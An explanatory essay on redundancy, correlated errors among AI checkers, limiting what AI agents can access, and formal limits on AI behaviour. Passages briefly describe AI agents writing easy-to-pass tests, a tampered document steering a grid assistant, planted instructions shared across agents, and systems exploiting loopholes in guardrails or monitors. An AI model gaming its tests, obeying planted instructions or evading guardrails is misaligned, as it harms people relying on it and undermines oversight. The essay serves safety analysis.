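As the CrowdStrike crash showed, a second copy of a program is a poor backup. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer, which ran the same software, shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Engineers had already proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the computer uses the result that most versions agree on.

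*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working from the same specification and without discussing it with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the answers against a 28th version they had good reason to trust.

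The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed in about 700 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Adding a second program still helped. Averaged over all possible pairs, two programs failed together in about 13 cases per million, which is about 50 times less often than a single program failed. If the failures had been independent, two programs would have failed together nearly 2,000 times less often than a single program failed.

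Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and the computer's rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Students at both universities made shared mistakes, so separating the teams had not prevented them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

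Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not apply to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. More broadly, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

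Two programs can also be useful without a vote if there is a safe response when they disagree. Swedish railways used a pair of programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. This works unless both programs make the same mistake.

AI models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with doing this. How much reliability they gain will depend on whether the models make the same mistakes.

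### Using one AI model to check another

Many companies use one AI model to check another's work because it is faster and cheaper than using people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models were. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

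Panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. With r at 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence predicted fewer than one. The questions were often ambiguous, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

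Correlations between pairs of systems' failures don't show how often all the systems fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including some of the strongest available in June 2026, all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key or the marking, because the best models should rarely miss problems at this level.

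Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one to trust. Models can also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

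A natural response is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by having pairs of models judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), then

chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

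If both models accept 1% of false claims and ρ is 0.1, the probability that both accept a given false claim is about 0.0011, almost the same as the probability that both generators fail. The correlation ρ has much the same effect as β.

In one comparison, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, that share rose slightly. Under the formula, a less accurate checker can cancel out the benefit of a lower correlation, which explains both results. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, though this figure also depends on how many false claims the test contained. But Chen found that a mix of models beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality, so variety can help if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

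Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, so counting these pairs gives a minimum number of shared errors. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

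These results suggest that a company could overestimate its AI checker by testing it only on planted mistakes. Suppose the company's AI agent makes 1,000 serious mistakes a year. If the checker catches 95% of the mistakes that testers planted but only 60% of the agent's own, 400 will get through, rather than the 50 the company might expect. The company therefore needs to test the checker on the agent's real mistakes, including those the checker approved. It can find some of the mistakes it approved by running the code or asking people to examine a random sample of approved work. These tests still wouldn't show how the checker performs against a model that is deliberately trying to deceive it, which none of the experiments tested.

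### Backups that reduce safety

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding backups can make a system less safe. He was writing about American plans to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

One reason is that every extra component adds complexity and another way for the whole system to fail. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, and an extra aircraft engine might explode. Downer gives an example with deliberately unrealistic numbers. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures destroys the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft can keep flying as long as one engine works. The chance of a crash is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Boeing used the same reasoning, with realistic figures, to argue that its 777 was safer with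 two engines. Many backups also need a device to detect a failure and switch over, and that device can fail too.

Another reason is that people may take less care if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. Adding a second guard might make the first less careful, a problem that doesn't arise with backup generators.

Backups can also encourage people to take more risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in January 1986. Engineers feared that cold weather would stop a rubber ring from sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets. Managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first wanted to delay the launch. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings. The sociologist Diane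 Vaughan put more blame on NASA's rules and culture, which had led people to accept growing risks as normal. The two explanations are compatible, since people who are used to accepting risks can easily treat a backup as permission to go ahead.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown how extra guards could reduce security, but not that they would. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard makes all of them less effective by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, a force of six is about 91% effective. A larger force can also have two people present for every critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure how well forces of different sizes perform.

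Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. Extra guards could reduce security if traitors infiltrated them, and shirking made this worse, but risk-taking alone did not reduce security. The simulation assumes that the mechanisms exist, so it cannot show how strong they are in practice. Bunn's tests would be more informative for that.

Giving backups different designs also recovers some of the lost benefit. Downer reports experiments in which these backups were safer than identical ones, though less safe than fully independent ones would have been. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a blocked pressure sensor does not affect the other two readings.

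### Questions to ask about a backup

An assessor who hears that a system has a backup should ask:

- What could disable both the main system and the backup? The answer should cover their location, power, cooling, software and maintenance crew, as well as the specification that both sets of designers followed.
- How does anyone know how often they fail together? By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without a joint failure. If the claim comes from multiplying two small numbers, the assessor should ask what value of β it assumes.
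- When did somebody last check that the backup works? In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a rarely used backup part could fail without anyone noticing.
- What detects the failure and switches to the backup, and what happens if that doesn't work?
- Can the backup cause an accident of its own?
- Have people become less careful, or started running the system harder, because they know the backup is there?
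- How much harm could the accident do if every backup failed?

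## Limiting what an AI system can affect

The most harm an AI system can do in one accident depends largely on what it has access to, much as the worst accident at a chemical plant depends largely on the hazardous chemicals it stores. A model that can only draft letters is much less dangerous than the same model with a company's bank login. To estimate the worst loss, an analyst needs to know what the system can access, how fast it can act, and which of its actions nobody could undo.

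A simple estimate combines these:

maximum loss = rate of damage × time to stop + irreversible losses

Part of the damage from an AI accident builds up while the system runs. The rest comes from single actions that do their harm at once, so stopping the system afterwards, however quickly, doesn't prevent it.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. The agent can pay out up to £10,000 a minute, read the customer database and email anyone. If staff need 20 minutes to stop it, faulty payments could cost up to £200,000. If emailing the database to a stranger would cost £5 million, the maximum loss is £5.2 million. Stopping the agent within one minute reduces this only to £5.01 million, because the email takes a second to send. Removing its access to outside email reduces the maximum to £200,000, even if staff still need 20 minutes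 to stop it.

This limit holds only if the payment cap and the off switch both work, the list of what the agent can reach is complete, and the agent doesn't find a way around its restrictions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program was ordinary software, but it had the same kind of access that companies now give to AI agents.

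The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what went wrong at Knight. Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order switched it on. The old code used to count the shares it bought or sold and stop once it had filled the customer's order. Engineers had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so now it never stopped. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own.

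The average loss was about $10 million a minute, or about 7% of the unwanted positions. If both averages had held throughout, earlier stops would have left these losses:

| What stops the program | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, after 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| A cutoff after ten minutes | about $1.5 billion | about $100 million |
| A cutoff after one minute | about $150 million | about $10 million |
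| An automatic stop at $2 million of positions | $2 million | about $140,000 |

The real losses would have differed somewhat, because smaller positions would have moved share prices less and the trading probably sped up partway through, for a reason explained below. The positions would also have exceeded a $2 million cap, because they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average and some orders would already have been on their way to the market. But even a cap that took effect ten seconds late would have prevented more than 99% of the loss. Unlike the limit on an insurance policy, the cap would have reduced the harm itself.

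Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed those emails as alarms, and staff didn't act on them.

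Knight also had no rule about when to disconnect a malfunctioning program. Its engineers tried to repair the program while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too. The time it takes to stop a system includes the time people spend working out what is wrong with it, unless they have agreed in advance to disconnect it first.

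### Which actions can people undo?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from those that only read information to those that nobody can reverse. An action counts as fully reversible only if somebody recorded the earlier state completely, the person or agent responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a confidential message from a public page restores the page, but people may already have read the message.

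Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% of the tools only read information. They put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. The labels are uncertain, though. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI model, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a less reversible class. An operator who trusts a first guess may therefore overestimate what people can undo.

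Saving a copy before every risky action helps undo an agent's mistakes on its owner's computers. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for agent security, would do this automatically, but acknowledges that restoring a copy cannot recall an email or reverse a change in somebody else's system. Restoring a copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, it erased work that somebody had added to a file since the copy was saved.

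Backups also have to be kept where the agent can't reach them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the original data and the backups. This is a common-cause failure, like a flood that cuts the main power and also disables the backup generators in the basement. Jarmak adds that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove any of its abilities.

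The usual advice is for an AI system to ask a person before taking an action that nobody can reliably undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives a precise rule for actions with uncertain results. An agent could act alone if it had a plan for undoing every possible result within a fixed budget, and would otherwise ask. But people may not examine such requests carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Perhaps nearly all of those requests were reasonable, but people who approve almost every request can easily approve a harmful one.

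### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In *Low stakes alignment*, he argues that developers can then let the system make mistakes and correct its behaviour by retraining it on them before anything irreversibly bad happens. For example, a week of bad film recommendations annoys people, but the developers can then fix the system.

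Christiano's formal version resembles the estimate for Knight Capital. Let ρ (rho) be the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay before developers can retrain the system on the results, counted in decisions. The most damage it can do before retraining is then ρk, which is a rate multiplied by a time. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people want, within a fixed multiple of

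ρk√T

Suppose ρ is £1, k is 100 and the fixed multiple is 1. After 10,000 decisions the total loss is at most £10,000, or £1 per decision. After a million decisions it is at most £100,000, or 10p per decision. The average keeps falling because √T grows more slowly than T. Mathematicians can prove a bound like this only for training problems simpler than those involving neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not have a proof.

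Critical capabilities fall outside this setting because ρ is too large. If one wrong command to a power grid could cost £10 billion, the bound is at least £10 billion. The system might make that mistake on its first day, and retraining it afterwards would not undo the blackout. Christiano also excludes situations where AI systems could quickly seize resources from people or corrupt their own training.

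Christiano introduced the idea of low-stakes settings to isolate one part of the alignment problem for research, but it also helps in deciding where to use AI. An operator can sometimes turn a high-stakes use into a low-stakes one by restricting what the system can access. A system that adjusts the heating in one office can learn from its mistakes, but one that can switch off every heater in a city at once may do too much harm before it learns.

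Low stakes alone do not make a system safe. Christiano warns that things could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes people do not understand. One reader of Christiano's essay has since argued that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem. That may be too optimistic. If it is right, though, most of the remaining danger comes from uses where a single decision can matter greatly, so limits on access become more important.

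### Budgets for groups of agents

Limiting each agent separately does not limit what many agents can do together. Three proposals try to address this. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives agents a damage budget that cannot grow when one agent delegates work to another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) restricts the combinations of actions that agents can perform alone or through each other. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) counts every agent's unrecoverable losses toward a shared total.

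| Proposal | What it guarantees | What has to be true | Who supplies the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | An agent never has a larger reach than the agent that delegated to it | Permissions only narrow, past spending carries over, and damage scores stay consistent | The organisation, which scores each resource and sets the ceiling |
| Parisel | A design that passes contains none of the combinations the policy forbids | The map of permissions and links between agents is complete | The owner of the security policy, who sets two thresholds and lists what must stay separate |
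| Mohammadi | The charges never add up to more than the budget | Agents' identities are genuine, the accounts agree, nobody counts a charge twice, and the prices come from a trusted source | Whoever writes and audits the price list, and whoever sets the budget |

Muruaga scores each resource from 0 to 1 based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard damage would be to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, an email to an outsider 0.78 and a company's main database 0.88. By default, each delegation cuts the ceiling to 70% of its previous value. An agent with a ceiling of 1 could use the database, but its helper, with a ceiling of 0.7, could not use the database or email outsiders. If the helper edits a shared document and then delegates, the next agent has a ceiling of 0.49, of which 0.40 is already used.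 The remaining 0.09 is less than the 0.14 needed to change a calendar entry.

The proof works whether or not the scores are sensible. If somebody gives the main database a score of 0.05, the last agent in the chain can use the database and the theorem still holds.

Muruaga's system also forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and then emailing an outsider. In one set of tests it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations, about 40% succeeded. Even with the full list, about 60% of attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. An agent can also read a file in one session and send it in another, since the system does not track actions across sessions.

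In Parisel's method, a company checks agents' permissions on paper before granting them. It arranges its resources in a tree and treats two actions as far apart if their branches meet only near the top, with a larger distance for sensitive resources. In an invented example, one agent can write audit evidence and read legal records. The distance between these actions is 0.875, above the threshold of 0.5, so the combination fails the check. The company also looks for agents that could influence each other, such as one that approves requests and another that writes the reports the first relies on.

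However, distance is a poor measure of harm. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so an agent that can start and shut down one nuclear power station would pass the distance test. Parisel describes distance as a measure of structure rather than severity, so a company would still need a separate limit on how much damage each action could do.

Mohammadi's budget is closest to the cap that Knight needed. In the main example, 50 purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. A warning of rising prices then leads all the agents to try to buy at once. In 300 simulations with limits only on individual agents, losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount, and 48 times with 1,000 agents. A shared budget kept losses to about half the tolerated amount by deducting 52% of each order's value from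 the budget in advance, although the company would lose only about 25% on average.

The simulations also tested a circuit breaker that stopped the agents once actual losses reached the limit. When it received loss information instantly, losses ended up 3% over the limit. When that information was delayed by the length of the buying rush, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. Charging before each action avoids this delay, but the charges have to be accurate. When they were half what they should have been, losses went over the limit in 32% of simulations. When the price shock also made orders harder to cancel, so that the company recovered 25% of their value instead of 75%, losses went over the limit in 59% of simulations, while the accounts showed no problem.

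Many agents making the same mistake at once is a realistic danger. Mohammadi examined public records of agents that were doing different tasks but had access to the same planted instruction, and found that on average 84% of them responded with the same action. An operator who adds up the agents' risks as though they were independent could therefore badly underestimate the total risk.

### Power, water and transport

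In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the systems that control physical equipment. According to Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, the guidance is for operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. CISA warns that a model of a plant can become less accurate over time and that AI could lead to safety processes being bypassed. It asks operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for the AI system failing.

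American agencies followed this in October 2026 with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommend bounded deployment, which they define as deliberately restricting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of its actions can spread. In practice, this means narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to reverse changes, and human approval. They also want operators to measure the time from detecting a failure to containing it, which is part of the time to stop.

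Thapa and colleagues give an example in which the AI system has no direct control over anything. An electricity company uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant relies on, which leads it to recommend an unsafe switching action. The operator is short of time and dealing with many alarms, and the advice looks like normal procedure, so the operator follows it. The extra strain spreads to neighbouring parts of the grid. An inventory of what an AI system can affect should therefore include the people likely to follow its advice. A limit on the switch, such as a relay that prevents a line from being overloaded, would still work if the operator believed bad advice.

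Stopping an AI system that runs a grid or a water supply is also harder than stopping Knight's trading program. Knight could have disconnected its program and traded less, but a grid or a water supply has to keep running, so somebody must take over when the AI system stops. The time to stop then includes the time staff need to take manual control, which could grow if they rarely practise.

### Nuclear weapons

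A nuclear launch is an extreme case of irreversible loss, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of the decision. In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them.

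These are political commitments, and neither included a way for other countries to check compliance. The 2022 wording is broader because it covers the information that leaders receive as well as the decision itself. This matters because the promise to keep a human in charge protects against a machine launching weapons on its own, but much less against a human acting on false information from a machine. A president with only minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning could keep full control of the decision and still make a catastrophic mistake.

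### The cost in speed and usefulness

The automatic checks take almost no time. Muruaga's took less than a thousandth of a second in nearly all cases, on an otherwise idle computer. Waiting for human approval takes much longer. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless tasks and found that an agent would have needed to ask for approval 1,904 times. If each answer took two minutes, that would add about three minutes to the average task. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have led to almost as many requests.

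Limits also prevent agents from finishing some legitimate work. In Muruaga's tests, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The drop varied a lot by type of work. With approvals available, completion of office tasks fell from 96% to 87%, while completion of travel bookings hardly changed.

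A shared budget causes the most delays when many agents want to act at once. Mohammadi's budget let through all the routine purchases before the price warning, but only 14% of the purchases in the rush that followed. Once the agents had spent the budget, even ordinary purchases had to wait until the next period. Doubling the budget would let more purchases through, but losses then exceeded what the company would tolerate in up to a third of simulations. A company might accept these delays more readily when controlling a water supply than when buying office supplies, because one bad action on a water supply could do far more harm than losing a day's work.

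Parkinson and colleagues suggest lending an agent permissions for short periods, so that it can do more when a task requires it without keeping the extra access permanently. In their example, an agent could hold permission to read a set of files for up to an hour and permission to change them for up to 20 minutes, and both would draw on a budget that slowly refills. They have not yet tested whether agents would use such a system well, and they point out that it limits how much access an agent holds, and for how long, rather than how much harm it does. An agent can leak a secret in seconds, so they recommend either forbidding any permission whose misuse could not be undone or requiring approval every time it is used.

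## Proving a limit on an AI system's behaviour

Permission budgets and similar controls limit what an AI system can access. Some researchers have instead tried to limit how a system chooses among the actions available to it, and to prove mathematically that the limit holds. This could help when a system needs broad access to do its job. A proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions are true.

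### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A simple design for an AI system scores every possible action and picks the one with the highest score. This is dangerous if the score leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

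Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, presented an alternative called a quantilizer at a conference in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, which is a set of actions with a probability for each, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from those at random.

Suppose the base contains a million equally likely trades, and 100 of them would cause a disaster. A random choice has a 0.0001 chance of disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random among the 10,000 trades with the highest scores. At worst, all 100 disastrous trades are among them, so the chance of disaster is 100 in 10,000, or 0.01. A system that always takes the highest-scoring trade could cause a disaster every time.

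The general proof is short. Let γ(a) be the base's probability for action a, and let c(a) be the action's cost, which is never negative. The actions in the top group have a combined base probability of q. Dividing each by q makes them add up to one, so the quantilizer never takes any action with a probability above γ(a)/q. Therefore

expected cost ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (expected cost of the base)/q

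If q is 0.01 and the base's expected cost is 0.0001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.01.

The proof works even if nobody knows which actions are costly. No other rule with the same guarantee can get a higher expected score. A rule that gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q would break the guarantee if that action were the only costly one. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under this ceiling because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the ceiling allows.

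A similar guarantee applies to a common way of using language models, in which a program generates 100 answers, scores them and keeps the best. The program can only choose an answer that the model generated, and the chance of an answer appearing among 100 is at most 100 times its chance of appearing in one attempt. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of generating a single answer and using it.

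### Where the quantilizer's guarantee stops

The guarantee limits only the average harm, so a single outcome can be far worse. If harm is measured in deaths, an expected harm of 0.0001 could be a one-in-10,000 chance of killing one person or a one-in-80-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make either event 100 times as likely.

Long runs of actions are a bigger practical problem. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 1%, giving a 0.0001 chance of disaster. If those actions have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each action separately takes both every time. Over n separate choices, the expected harm can grow by a factor of (1/q)ⁿ instead of 1/q. A developer can avoid this by making the system choose once among complete plans, but the system then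 does no better than the top 1% of the plans a person might have made.

The guarantee is also useless if the base is unsafe. With q = 0.01, a base that causes a disaster 2% of the time gives an upper limit of 200% on the chance of disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, asks where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate. *When to use quantilization* argues that people specifying a goal may forget some dangers, but should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. That is reasonable for familiar work, but there is no record of how safely a person would run every power station in a country at once. Even for familiar work, by the rule of three, only a very long record without a disaster could show that the base is safe enough.

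*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, rejects this kind of limit because it weakens all of a system's planning, including the harmless parts. The plan gives more support to training that ignores long-term results. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, including one in which an AI agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards the final result, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Training that ignores later results rewards the tests separately, according to whether an overseer approves of them, so the agent gains nothing later by making them easy. This removes one reason to cheat but does not limit how much harm the agent could cause.

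### Penalising side effects

Another approach subtracts points from a system for changing the world more than its task requires. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty based on relative reachability, which measures how many situations a system can no longer bring about because of its actions.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. There are four possible situations, because the robot can be on the left or the right and the vase can be whole or broken. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only two. Crossing directly earns ten points and breaks the vase, while going round it earns nine. If the penalty for losing all four situations is four points, the penalty for losing half is two, so the direct route is worth only eight and the robot goes round. If the penalty for losing all four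 is only one point, the direct route is worth 9.5 and the robot breaks the vase.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. The method gives a system extra goals that it never has to pursue, and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them. Suppose an office robot has to make tea, and its extra goals are sorting the post and cleaning the floor. If it does nothing, it could score ten on each. Making tea normally leaves it able to score ten and nine, an average change of 0.5. Taking the building's master key would let it make tea faster, but would also raise the other scores to 16 and 14, an average change of five. If the tea is worth ten points normally and 12 with the key, subtracting the average change leaves 9.5 and seven, so the robot does not take the key. Because the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it discourages a system from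 gathering more power than it needs.

Both methods compare the system's effects with a baseline situation. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, a robot may try to stop changes it had nothing to do with, such as people eating the food in the fridge. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the robot never acted, the robot can lower its penalty by undoing its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the robot can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

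Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, because a vase that is already safe stays safe if the robot does nothing. But the robot may then have no reason to turn off a tap it opened earlier, because the flood is now what would happen if it did nothing.

A penalty on side effects also doesn't limit how large they can be. As the direct route past the vase showed, a system will cause any side effect if the reward is large enough compared with the penalty. When there are too many situations to list, the system also has to estimate the penalty, and its estimate may leave out the effects that matter most.

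### Rejecting actions that might be harmful

A guardrail can refuse an action outright if the action seems too likely to do harm. The difficulty is that several theories of how the world works may fit the evidence and disagree about the danger. Suppose a system is considering an action, and three theories remain:

| Theory | How plausible it is | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
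| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 40% |

The average of the theories' predicted risks, weighted by plausibility, is 0.67%, so a guardrail with a 1% risk limit would allow the action, which is a mistake if theory B or C is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible enough to take seriously.

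They rank the theories by plausibility and keep each one that has at least a share α (alpha) of the combined plausibility of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B, puts the risk at 2% and refuses. If α is 0.005, it also keeps C and puts the risk at 40%. They prove that if

α < δ × (starting plausibility of the true theory)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ (delta), the true theory never drops off the list. The highest prediction on the list is then at least as high as the true risk.

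The proof assumes that the true theory was among the candidates from the start, with a plausibility above zero. Nobody knows what that plausibility was, so we can't be sure that α is small enough. If the true theory's initial plausibility was one in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α has to be below one in 20,000. The guardrail then has to take some very unlikely theories into account, and one of them will often predict harm.

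Bengio and colleagues used a simulated game to test a guardrail that refused any action whose estimated risk of harm exceeded a limit, α. In each round of up to 25 turns, a player chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a low α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by refusing almost everything, so the player earned little. With an α close to 1, it refused very little and explosions were frequent. At a limit of 10% per action, explosions were common even when the guardrail used the true theory of how the game worked. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million actions, the limit would have to be about one in 100 million per action.

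The guardrail limits the probability of harm but not its size, because the proof treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't. If harm means losing more than £1 million, the same limit applies to a loss of £2 million and a loss of £2 trillion. An operator could set stricter limits for larger losses, as Farmer did for reactors, but each would still limit only the probability.

The guardrail also has to estimate plausibility and risk, usually with a neural network. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects these estimates to improve with more computing power, so safety could grow along with capability. But he asks how to stop the AI system proposing the actions from finding loopholes in the estimates. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous actions, a system that searches through many thousands of them will probably find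 one that gets through.

### Could the guardrail itself be dangerous?

A guardrail that secretly pursued a goal could approve harmful actions on purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a proof about how likely training is to produce such a system. The paper proposes training a predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

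The proof groups all the predictors that training could produce by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

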